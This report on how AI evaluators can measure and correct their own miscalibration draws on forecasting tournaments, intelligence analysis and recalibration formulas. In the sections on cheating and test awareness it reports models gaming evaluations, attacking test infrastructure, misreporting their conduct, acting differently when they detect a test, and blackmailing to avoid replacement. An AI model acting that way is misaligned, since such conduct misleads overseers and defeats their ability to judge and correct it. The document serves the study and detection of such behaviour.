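*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of group decisions, covering 3,189 groups. Discussion helped groups whose members already had all the facts, but not the groups that needed it most, whose facts were split among members. Groups talked far more about facts that everyone knew than about facts that only one member knew. AI evaluators could have the same problem. If three institutes had identical test scores for a model, and each had also noticed a different oddity in its behavior, a joint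 meeting might spend most of its time on the scores. A chair could counter this by asking each institute to begin with what only it knows.

Sharing answers can also make evaluators' agreement weaker evidence, even if it helps each evaluator. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Some saw other students' answers between rounds, and others did not. Among those who did, the estimates moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group's average did not become noticeably more accurate. Simon Farrell pointed out that the typical student's own estimate did improve, because it moved towards the average.

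Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put 1,360 people into groups of 40. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate as people revised their estimates, because those closer to the truth tended to revise less. When everyone saw the answer of one central person, the group moved towards that answer, whether or not it was right.

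AI evaluation may be closer to the second arrangement, because many forecasters rely on METR's measurements. Evaluators can reduce this influence by recording their own estimates before they see anyone else's. That would preserve their independent errors but would not remove an assumption they all held from the start.

### Which kinds of dissent help

The Senate committee criticized the agencies for not using devil's advocates, but the evidence for that remedy is mixed. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups came up with more and better solutions when critics sincerely disagreed than when they were assigned the role. People may find it easy to dismiss a colleague who is only playing a part. Still, a devil's advocate seems better than nothing. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups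 with one made better decisions than groups that had only an expert's recommendation.

Sincere dissent helps even when the dissenters are wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave groups of three a puzzle like the one about the student president. Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even if no member had preferred that candidate at first. The divided groups discussed the facts for longer and shared more of them.

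Nobody can assign sincere disagreement, so an evaluator has to find people who already disagree with it. METR could ask Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic risk, to review a draft before its staff settle on a verdict. It could also ask someone who thinks its verdicts are too reassuring. The presidential commission on Iraq wanted groups of official contrarians, but warned that a 1970s exercise had challenged the intelligence agencies only by taking a harder line.

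There is little controlled evidence that it helps to have an outside red team attack a conclusion to find its weak points. Two cases from intelligence on Iraq are discouraging. The CIA had contractors study the aluminum tubes, but supplied all their information and gave them a single day. Israeli intelligence appointed a team to challenge the usual view of Iraq's weapons, but found its arguments unpersuasive. A red team therefore needs its own access to the evidence, and even then it may not convince anyone. UK AISI already has a red team that attacks the systems AI companies use to monitor their models. It could let a similar team attack its own evaluations.

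In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree in advance what each result would mean. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez tried this in the 1980s, after their experiments had given opposite answers on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they traced much of the conflict to the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained why they were assigning a goal, while Erez's had announced it curtly. Neither side had recognized how much this choice mattered, and evaluators need to find choices of this kind.

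The method doesn't always produce agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The participants identified questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the most important was whether METR or a similar body would report that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected even this to narrow the gap only slightly.

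For AI evaluators, adversarial collaboration probably works better for disputes about measurement than for disputes about catastrophe. Naam and METR, for instance, could test how well time horizons predict real work by choosing a set of real projects together and writing down their predictions before any model attempted them.

### Writing the assumptions down

All these remedies depend on knowing which assumptions to challenge, but evaluators seldom list theirs in one place. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed that regulators require AI developers to publish each assumption, with their reasons for believing it, whenever they use test results to argue that a system is safe. Outside experts would review the reasons.

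The proposal lists three assumptions behind tests of existing models. Evaluators assume that they have considered every important way the system could cause harm, that a system which fails their practice tasks would also fail the dangerous task those stand in for, and that they have drawn out the system's full ability. Another seven assumptions concern future models, such as that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous abilities do. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to justify some of these assumptions when the danger is a human misusing AI. They see no good way to justify most of them when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, because such a system might find methods that no human would think of. They also note that a good track record could earn evaluators some trust in their forecasts, but that no such records existed.

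Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They say many of these assumptions currently lack a good justification, so this rule could stop most work on the largest models. Someone who rejects this rule can still accept the case for publishing the list of assumptions. Evaluators could voluntarily publish the assumptions behind their own verdicts, along with the observation that would show each one to be false.

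A list of assumptions can include only those that somebody has noticed. Barnett and Thiergart warned that a model might deliberately underperform, but did not discuss whether it might cheat to pass a test. The omission was natural because they were asking when a test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Within two years, cheating had become a serious problem for evaluators.

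### Does a pass mean the model did the task?

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted targets or breaking the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the system running the test. CyberScoop listed the five models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

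UK AISI found the cheating by having another AI model read the full record of each run. Simpler methods would have missed much of it. When the institute asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

The institute also reads records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. But it estimated how often its AI monitor misses cheating by testing the monitor on examples that people had already identified. Those examples can't include cheating that people overlooked, so the monitor may miss more than the estimate implies. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

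Even when evaluators detect every case of cheating, they have to decide how to count it, and this choice strongly affected METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks but cheats on 15 of those 50. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts the 15 as successes, 35% if it counts them as failures and 41% if it leaves them out. The 35% figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the 15 without cheating.

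There had been warnings. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that during a hacking exercise for its o1 model, the target computer failed to start. The model found a weakness in the system hosting the test, restarted the target with a changed command and read the answer directly. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks. UK AISI's most striking case in 2026 also began with an exercise that a setup error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

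Both impossible exercises were accidents, but evaluators could have included some on purpose. If nobody can solve a task honestly, any pass must involve cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used this idea with programming tasks whose automatic checks contradicted the instructions. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Including a few such tasks in every evaluation since 2024 would have taken little effort and given evaluators an early estimate of cheating, at least of the kinds that work on impossible tasks.

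Evaluators can also recheck their past evaluations. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its records for cheating. If every evaluator did the same and published corrected scores, outsiders could see how much this one assumption had distorted earlier results.

### Do models behave the same way when nobody is testing them?

Evaluators want to know how a model will behave in ordinary use, but they mostly see how it behaves in tests. In March 2024, Anthropic staff described a test in which Claude 3 Opus had to find a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents. The model found it and remarked that someone might have put the sentence there to test whether the model was paying attention.

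*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) then measured how well models can recognize tests, using 1,000 records from tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models can also find out who is testing them. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to conceal its location. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

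Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Agentic Misalignment*, models read fictional company emails and learned that the person planning to replace them was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the person in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. If it had concluded that it was in a test in 70% of runs, an evaluator would have measured an overall blackmail rate of about 21%, well below the 55.1% rate when it thought the situation was real. The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the model may have chosen its conclusion to suit what it was about to do.

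Tests can also make models look worse than they are. The blackmail scenario closed off the harmless options until blackmail was the obvious way for the model to avoid replacement. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that UK AISI researchers criticized the methods of some studies of this kind. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the blackmail study, replied that the team had always presented it as a stress test, not as normal use. A model can recognize the scenario as artificial and behave better than it normally would, but the scenario can also push it into behavior that rarely occurs elsewhere. Nobody can tell from the scenario alone which effect is larger.

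Evaluators also make tests unrealistic on purpose. For the July 2026 exercise in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations, UK AISI turned on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It acknowledged that the public does not normally get the models in that form. When it later replayed the incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at noticing tests, or both.

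Evaluators could have checked this earlier by comparing a model's behavior on two versions of the same task. The remark about pizza toppings gave them a reason to start in 2024. One version would have the usual signs of a test, such as an invented company and a convenient temptation. The other would come from real work, with the user's permission and safeguards against harm. Evaluators could trust their ordinary tests somewhat more if the model behaved the same way on both, and could publish both rates if it didn't.

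In 2025, Anthropic tried a more direct check by suppressing signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the recognition of a test. In some cases, the model then behaved worse. This method doesn't require a perfectly realistic scenario, but it requires access to the model's internals. Suppressing the signals may also disturb other parts of the model, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated signals.

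Evaluators who worry about test awareness can make the same mistake as the Iraq analysts. If they attribute every bad result to a dangerous model and every good result to a model that noticed the test, no result can reassure them. They can avoid this by stating beforehand how much less suspicious they will become if a model behaves equally well in both versions of a task.

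## Correcting judgments by training, teamwork, aggregation and recalibration

An evaluator that found that its 90% claims came true only 80% of the time could train its staff, have them work in teams, average their opinions, or adjust their stated probabilities afterwards. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly on people who forecast world politics. Most helped, but largely by reducing noise, which is not the error that independent evaluators share.

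### The tournaments for American intelligence

In September 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a contest in which five university groups forecast world events. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups. Friedman and colleagues later used forecasts from this contest to study rounding.

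The project also used the contest to run experiments, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, it recruited 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. About 650 traded in prediction markets, and the project randomly assigned the rest to different kinds of training and teamwork. Some worked alone, some also worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25. Because the assignment was random, later differences in accuracy were probably due to the training and the teams.

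A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and people could change their forecasts at any time. The project scored each day's forecast with the Brier score and showed everyone their results. It paid $150 for the first year to anyone who forecast enough questions, regardless of accuracy.

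The most effective training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The table shows the second year's Brier scores, halved to match the 0-to-1 scale used so far.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
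| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork improved the scores of untrained people by 18%. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of the tournament's four years.

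The superforecasters did better still, but they were not chosen at random. They were the 60 best performers of the first year, whom the project put into five teams of twelve. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that this did not happen in either of the next two years. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while ordinary teams made 1.6. The comparison can't separate the effects of talent, effort and working with each other.

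Trained teams forecast better on average, but they could still do worse when an event was surprising. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. An AI evaluator that learned to make better forecasts in general could likewise do worse on the rare event that mattered most.

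### Overconfidence and its opposite

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined 494,552 forecasts from the competition's first three years. They compared the probability that people gave to their favored outcome with how often that outcome occurred. In summary, they report overconfidence of about 3%, which fell to 1% when forecasters both received training and worked in teams.

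| Forecasters | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Teams, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Teams, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly made people less confident, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. People in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers, and those who called themselves experts on a question were not noticeably more accurate.

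These forecasters were well calibrated before anyone trained them, perhaps because they received regular scores and had little to gain from bold claims. The good results may not extend to very unlikely events, since IARPA avoided questions whose answers it considered more than 90% certain. The forecasters did worst when they were most confident. Outcomes they called certain occurred only 84% of the time, while those they rated 95% likely occurred 90% of the time. AI evaluators make many of their most important claims with this much confidence.

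Training can also make calibration worse. Kelly and Mandel gave their 70 Canadian analysts a commercial course of three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback. The course taught them to start with very wide ranges and to think of reasons they might be wrong. Afterwards, the analysts were less overconfident about their ranges but even more underconfident about true-or-false statements. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

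The study had no untrained comparison group, but the simplest explanation is that the course lowered the analysts' confidence about everything. That helps only people who are too confident. An evaluator should therefore score its own claims to find out whether it is overconfident before it takes a course to correct overconfidence.

### Bias, information and noise

Better scores don't show which kind of error a method has removed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for finding out, and illustrates it with coins. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the chance of two heads. With no other knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary because the forecaster has useful information. A forecaster who also sees the first toss,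 but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, will say 60% or 0%. This forecaster is biased, because the answers average 30% instead of 25%. Another forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. That forecaster also says 50% or 0%, but the variation is noise because the unrelated toss carries no useful information.

For real events, the model assumes that everything relevant adds up to a hidden total, *Z\**, and that the event happens if this total is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of the total, *Z*. Then

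*bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]*

*information = Cov(Z, Z\*)*

*noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)*

Bias is how far the forecaster's impressions are from the truth on average. Information is how closely those impressions move with the truth, and noise is the variation in them that is unrelated to the truth. Nobody can observe *Z* or *Z\**, but researchers can estimate all three quantities if they have enough forecasts and outcomes.

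Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each method removed.

| Method | By reducing bias | By adding information | By reducing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters, compared with ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

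Training was designed to reduce bias, but nearly nine-tenths of its gain came from reducing noise. For both teams and superforecasters, reducing noise accounted for about half of the gain and reducing bias for about a third. The evidence on bias is much firmer for teams. The model gives a probability of nearly 100% that teams reduced bias, but only 73% that superforecasters had less bias than ordinary trained teams.

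Most groups in the tournament overestimated the probability of changes from the status quo, which happened on only about a fifth of the questions. Teams may have reduced this bias because the project had told their members to challenge each other and look for good evidence. Anyone could also discover the error by looking up how often such changes had happened before. AI evaluators have no such history for a new kind of danger, so teamwork would probably help them less.

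The model's "noise" is broader than the scatter that averaging removes. It includes overconfidence, which is why the training could lower both. It also includes errors that many people share on a question, as long as those errors are too high on some questions and too low on others. If all evaluators overrated one AI model and underrated the next, Satopää and colleagues would count these errors as noise, but averaging the evaluators' opinions would not remove them.

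### What averaging removes

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used the same model to study ways of combining forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people reduced noise, which improved their Brier score by about 0.07. It also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05.

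Averaging forecasts can add bias because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 2%, a careless forecaster can be 30 points too high but only two points too low, so the average is too close to 50%. Converting the probabilities to a scale without limits before averaging almost eliminated this problem. But neither the conversion nor adding more forecasters changed the forecasters' original bias.

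Prediction markets reduced bias and noise and brought in more information. They gave the best results of any method that needed no record of past accuracy, though the comparison covered only one year. Traders can profit by correcting a bias if they recognize it before the question closes. A market in claims about AI models would give traders that incentive only if someone eventually determined whether the claims were true.

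Among the methods that used past results, adjusting the average with a formula fitted to those results accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias. Giving more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters mainly reduced noise.

### The trial of competing hypotheses

After American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, Congress required them to use structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then scores how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to 2. Only the negative scores count, and the analyst favours the explanation with the fewest marks against it.

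This procedure can discard most of the evidence. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. A rival explanation has almost no support, but the fifth piece contradicts it only mildly. The first explanation scores −2 and the rival scores −1, so the rival wins. The procedure also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was beforehand.

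*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the technique on fifty British analysts. Half learned it and then used it, while the others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards. All of them judged which of four tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

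The analysts who used the technique were better at recognizing which evidence was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's. Statistical adjustment worked far better. Many analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that did not add up to 100%, so the researchers changed them just enough to make them do so. If an analyst had said 40%, 35%, 25% and 20%, for instance, subtracting five points from each would make the total 100%. Making this adjustment and then averaging the answers across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

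The trial was small, most of the analysts had little experience, and real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. But a second experiment, reported in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), also found no benefit. It compared the technique with one based on Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, and neither made analysts more accurate. An AI evaluator should therefore test a structured method on cases with known answers before requiring staff to use it.

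Evaluators can make their probabilities add up to 100% without knowing the outcomes. This could have corrected Friedman's officials, whose answers to opposite versions of a question added up to 110%. But it can only remove errors that show up as contradictions. If an evaluator gives a dangerous model a 10% chance of being dangerous and a 90% chance of being safe, the probabilities already add up, so the error would remain.

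### The recalibration formula

Mandel and Barnes corrected their underconfident Canadian analysts with this formula, where *f* is the original probability and *t* the adjusted one:

*t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)*

A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the formula raises the odds to the power *a*. This moves every probability away from 50% if *a* is greater than 1, which corrects underconfidence, or towards 50% if *a* is less than 1, which corrects overconfidence.

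Mandel and Barnes tried values of *a* from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 worked best. It turns 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, into about 92%, because 3 to the power of 2.2 gives odds of about 11.2 to 1. The typical gap between the analysts' probabilities and the results fell from 12.7% to 4.2%. The formula keeps forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't change discrimination. The analysts' Brier score would therefore have improved from 0.074 to about 0.060.

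Policymakers might find a number such as 91.8% odd, so the researchers also rounded each forecast to the nearest point on the analysts' own scale. This worked almost as well, with a typical gap of 4.6%, but it turned every nine-in-ten forecast into a certainty, which would be reckless in a safety verdict.

For the invented evaluator whose 90% claims came true 80% of the time, the right value is the logarithm of the true odds divided by the logarithm of the stated odds:

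*a = ln(4) / ln(9) ≈ 0.63*

This value also turns 10% into 20%. The table shows what both values do to other probabilities.

| Original probability | With *a* = 2.2 | With *a* = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 25% | 8% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 92% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 80% |

The top row shows why it is dangerous to use the formula where an evaluator has no record. The Canadian value, which comes from forecasts about ordinary politics, would change a 1% estimate of the risk of disaster to about 1 in 25,000. An evaluator should apply a correction only to probabilities similar to those in its scored claims.

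### Making averages more extreme

The same formula can correct an average that is too cautious because each judge knows something different. Suppose three evaluators start by thinking that a model is as likely as not to have a dangerous ability. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the three pieces are independent, someone who knew all of them would multiply the odds together:

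*(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 93%*

The average of the three opinions is still only 70%. Raising its odds to the power of 3 gives the right answer.

But if all three evaluators had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would already be right and the formula's result would be badly overconfident. The right power is therefore between 1 and 3, depending on how much evidence the evaluators share.

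The tournament data support this. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that usually makes averages more extreme because it assumes that some disagreement comes from people knowing different things. It worked well for people who had forecast alone, but it did worse than an average on the unlimited scale for groups almost entirely of teammates, who had already shared what they knew. For superforecasters, plain averaging did about as well as more complicated methods, except shortly before questions closed.

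AI evaluators often rely on the same evidence, such as METR's time horizons, so making the average of their judgments more extreme would be risky. The risk is greater with AI graders, because even when Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would have been.

### Short records and changing models

Mandel and Barnes estimated a single number from 1,514 forecasts and measured the improvement on the same forecasts, which overstates it. The effect is probably small with so many forecasts, but it could be larger for an AI evaluator that has only twenty.

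Suppose a perfectly calibrated evaluator has made twenty independent claims at 90%. Two should fail on average, but there is a 13% chance that four or more will. If exactly four failed, the evaluator would calculate *a* = 0.63 and start saying 80% when it should say 90%. There is also a 12% chance that none would fail, in which case the formula would turn every 90% into 100%. So about a quarter of the time, luck would lead a calibrated evaluator to make its judgments considerably worse.

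The evaluator can reduce this risk by making only part of the correction until its record is longer. One way is to add to the record fifty imaginary claims at 90%, of which 45 came true. With four real failures out of twenty, the combined success rate would be 61 out of 70, or 87%. *a* would then be 0.87, and 90% would become 87% instead of 80%. The imaginary claims would matter less as real ones accumulated. Satopää and colleagues recommend a statistical technique with a similar effect, because they found that recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts made far ahead.

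A long record can also mislead if conditions have changed. The Canadian analysts stayed underconfident for years, so a correction based on their old forecasts would probably have suited their new ones. AI evaluators have less reason to expect an old correction to keep working. At METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, AI models' time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so by the time a one-year claim resolves, the evaluator may be judging very different models with different tasks and tools.

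The direction of the error can also change. If an evaluator stopped underrating models because it improved its elicitation, applying the old correction would make it overrate them.

People may also correct themselves. If the overconfident evaluator's staff learned about their record and began to say 80% instead of 90%, the formula would correct them a second time, to about 71%. An evaluator therefore needs to record the original judgments alongside the adjusted ones, and to re-estimate the correction whenever its staff, methods or training change. Claims that resolve within weeks are the most useful for re-estimating it, even if they are less important.

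### Which methods can reach a shared bias

The three invented evaluators from the start gave average probabilities of 50% for the ten likelier models and 10% for the others, when the true shares were 80% and 30%. Raising or lowering *a* can't fix this, because the formula never changes 50%. The evaluators' error was to rate every model too low, not to be too confident or too cautious. Correcting it takes a second number, *k*, which multiplies the odds:

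*adjusted odds = k × (original odds)ᵃ*

With *k* = 4 and *a* = 1, even odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or about 31%.

| Correction | Likelier models (truth: 80%) | Less likely models (truth: 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the three evaluators | 50% | 10% |
| Using only the most accurate evaluator | 55% | 15% |
| Formula with *a* = 2.2 | 50% | 0.8% |
| Formula with *a* = 0.63 | 50% | 20% |
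| Multiplying the odds by 4 | 80% | 31% |

Averaging can't reduce the shared bias. Choosing the best evaluator helps only as much as the evaluators differ, and here even the best one's estimates are 25 points too low for the likelier models. Probability training would likely reduce the noise in their estimates but leave most of the bias, as it did in the tournament. Teamwork could reduce the bias if one member had evidence the others lacked or doubted an assumption the others made. If they all believed the same thing for the same reasons, discussion wouldn't help them correct it.

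Recalibration can correct a bias that evaluators share even when nobody understands its cause, but it requires known outcomes, and estimating *k* takes many of them. A result of eight models out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the right multiplier for the more likely models alone could be anything from about 0.8 to 39. Known-answer tests could provide more outcomes quickly, but a correction based on planted flaws would work on real ones only if evaluators misjudged both in the same way.

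## Who keeps the score, and what makes scorekeeping last

An evaluator can correct a shared bias only with a record of outcomes that takes years to build, and organizations seldom score themselves for that long. Between 2008 and 2018, US defense and intelligence research agencies launched a dozen forecasting programs. Nearly all of them ended despite promising results, according to a Lawfare article that Horowitz co-wrote.

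### Three attempts in government

In 2010, IARPA and the office responsible for analytic standards under the Director of National Intelligence started the American prediction market that Stastny and Lehner compared with intelligence reports. About 4,300 people with access to a classified network made roughly 190,000 forecasts on it, as Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Yet one official estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran.

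IARPA develops new methods and relies on other offices to adopt them. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mission, and the funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies had made so little use of the market and of the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics: analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office had the job of promoting them. One interviewee suspected that mid-level officials feared a lasting record of their mistakes. Fifty-six percent blamed a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 48% thought that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% said the platforms were too hard to use.

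These explanations are the opinions of people who already knew the programs. Some of the indifference may also have been reasonable, since Mandel doubted that anyone had shown that the market was more accurate than the agencies' reports.

Britain's equivalent, Cosmic Bazaar, has had more influence. The government launched it in April 2020, and within a year 1,300 civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They use only public information and forecast anonymously, so a junior official can contradict an ambassador. In October 2020, their forecasts about Mozambique suggested a greater risk of jihadist violence than officials had assumed, and others in government looked at the country more closely.

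By February 2023, Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters. It and an American platform were asking their users the same questions, including some about AI (INFER, 2023). In August 2024, the UK government was looking for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software (Cabinet Office, 2024), which suggests it still wanted such a platform, but not necessarily that Cosmic Bazaar was still running.

The Canadian record began in a single division, whose director, Alan Barnes, later scored it with Mandel. The analysts who made the forecasts were also the record's main users, because the finished reports left out the numbers. The scored forecasts stop in December 2011, and it is unclear whether the analysts kept assigning probabilities after that.

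Ownership is one likely reason for the difference between the American and British platforms. Cosmic Bazaar is run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a team the government created in response to Lord Butler's review of the Iraq intelligence, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*. Improving assessments was therefore already the team's job. The American market never had an owner of that kind. If an AI evaluator's scoring depends on one enthusiastic researcher, it could end as soon as that person leaves.

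Both platforms scored people who volunteered to forecast, whereas the Canadian division scored the judgments in its own reports. An AI evaluator could run a forecasting contest among its staff and still not know whether its published judgments were well calibrated.

### Blame for the last mistake

Organizations that don't keep score still hear about their worst errors. American intelligence agencies were blamed for failing to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, and soon afterwards for reporting Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that didn't exist. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency's easiest response to blame is to avoid repeating its last mistake. It becomes quicker to raise the alarm after a missed threat and slower after a false alarm, but no better at telling real threats from false ones.

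Suppose an evaluator examines 100 AI models, 20 of them dangerous. The table shows three ways it might perform.

| | Dangerous models flagged (of 20) | Safe models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about raising alarms | 12 | 8 |
| Quick to raise alarms | 17 | 24 |
| Better tests | 17 | 8 |

Criticism over one missed danger could push the evaluator from the first row to the second, and criticism over a false alarm could push it back, but it distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones about equally well in both rows. Only a count of hits and false alarms over many models would show whether that ability had stayed the same or better tests had moved the evaluator to the third row.

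Some critics suspect METR of leniency, and others suspect it of alarmism. A single prominent error could strengthen either group's case, regardless of the rest of METR's record.

### Three possible scorekeepers

Somebody has to decide which claims came true. An evaluator could do this itself, ask a peer such as another evaluator or a safety institute, or appoint an outside panel.

| Scorekeeper | Access to evidence | Cost | Assumptions shared with the evaluator |
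|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Full | Lowest | All |
| A peer body | Partial, with the developer's consent | Moderate | Many |
| An outside panel | Little, unless the developer agrees to more | Highest | Fewest, if members come from other fields |

An evaluator can score itself with little extra work because it already has the evidence and understands the claims. A few generous readings can hide a bias, though. An evaluator that makes fifty claims at 90% confidence and gets ten wrong is overconfident, but it will appear perfectly calibrated if it counts five of those ten as close enough to right.

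A peer would have less reason to be generous, unless it expected the evaluator to score its claims in return. It would also know how tests go wrong. But if it used the same flawed test, it might accept the result as proof that a claim was true.

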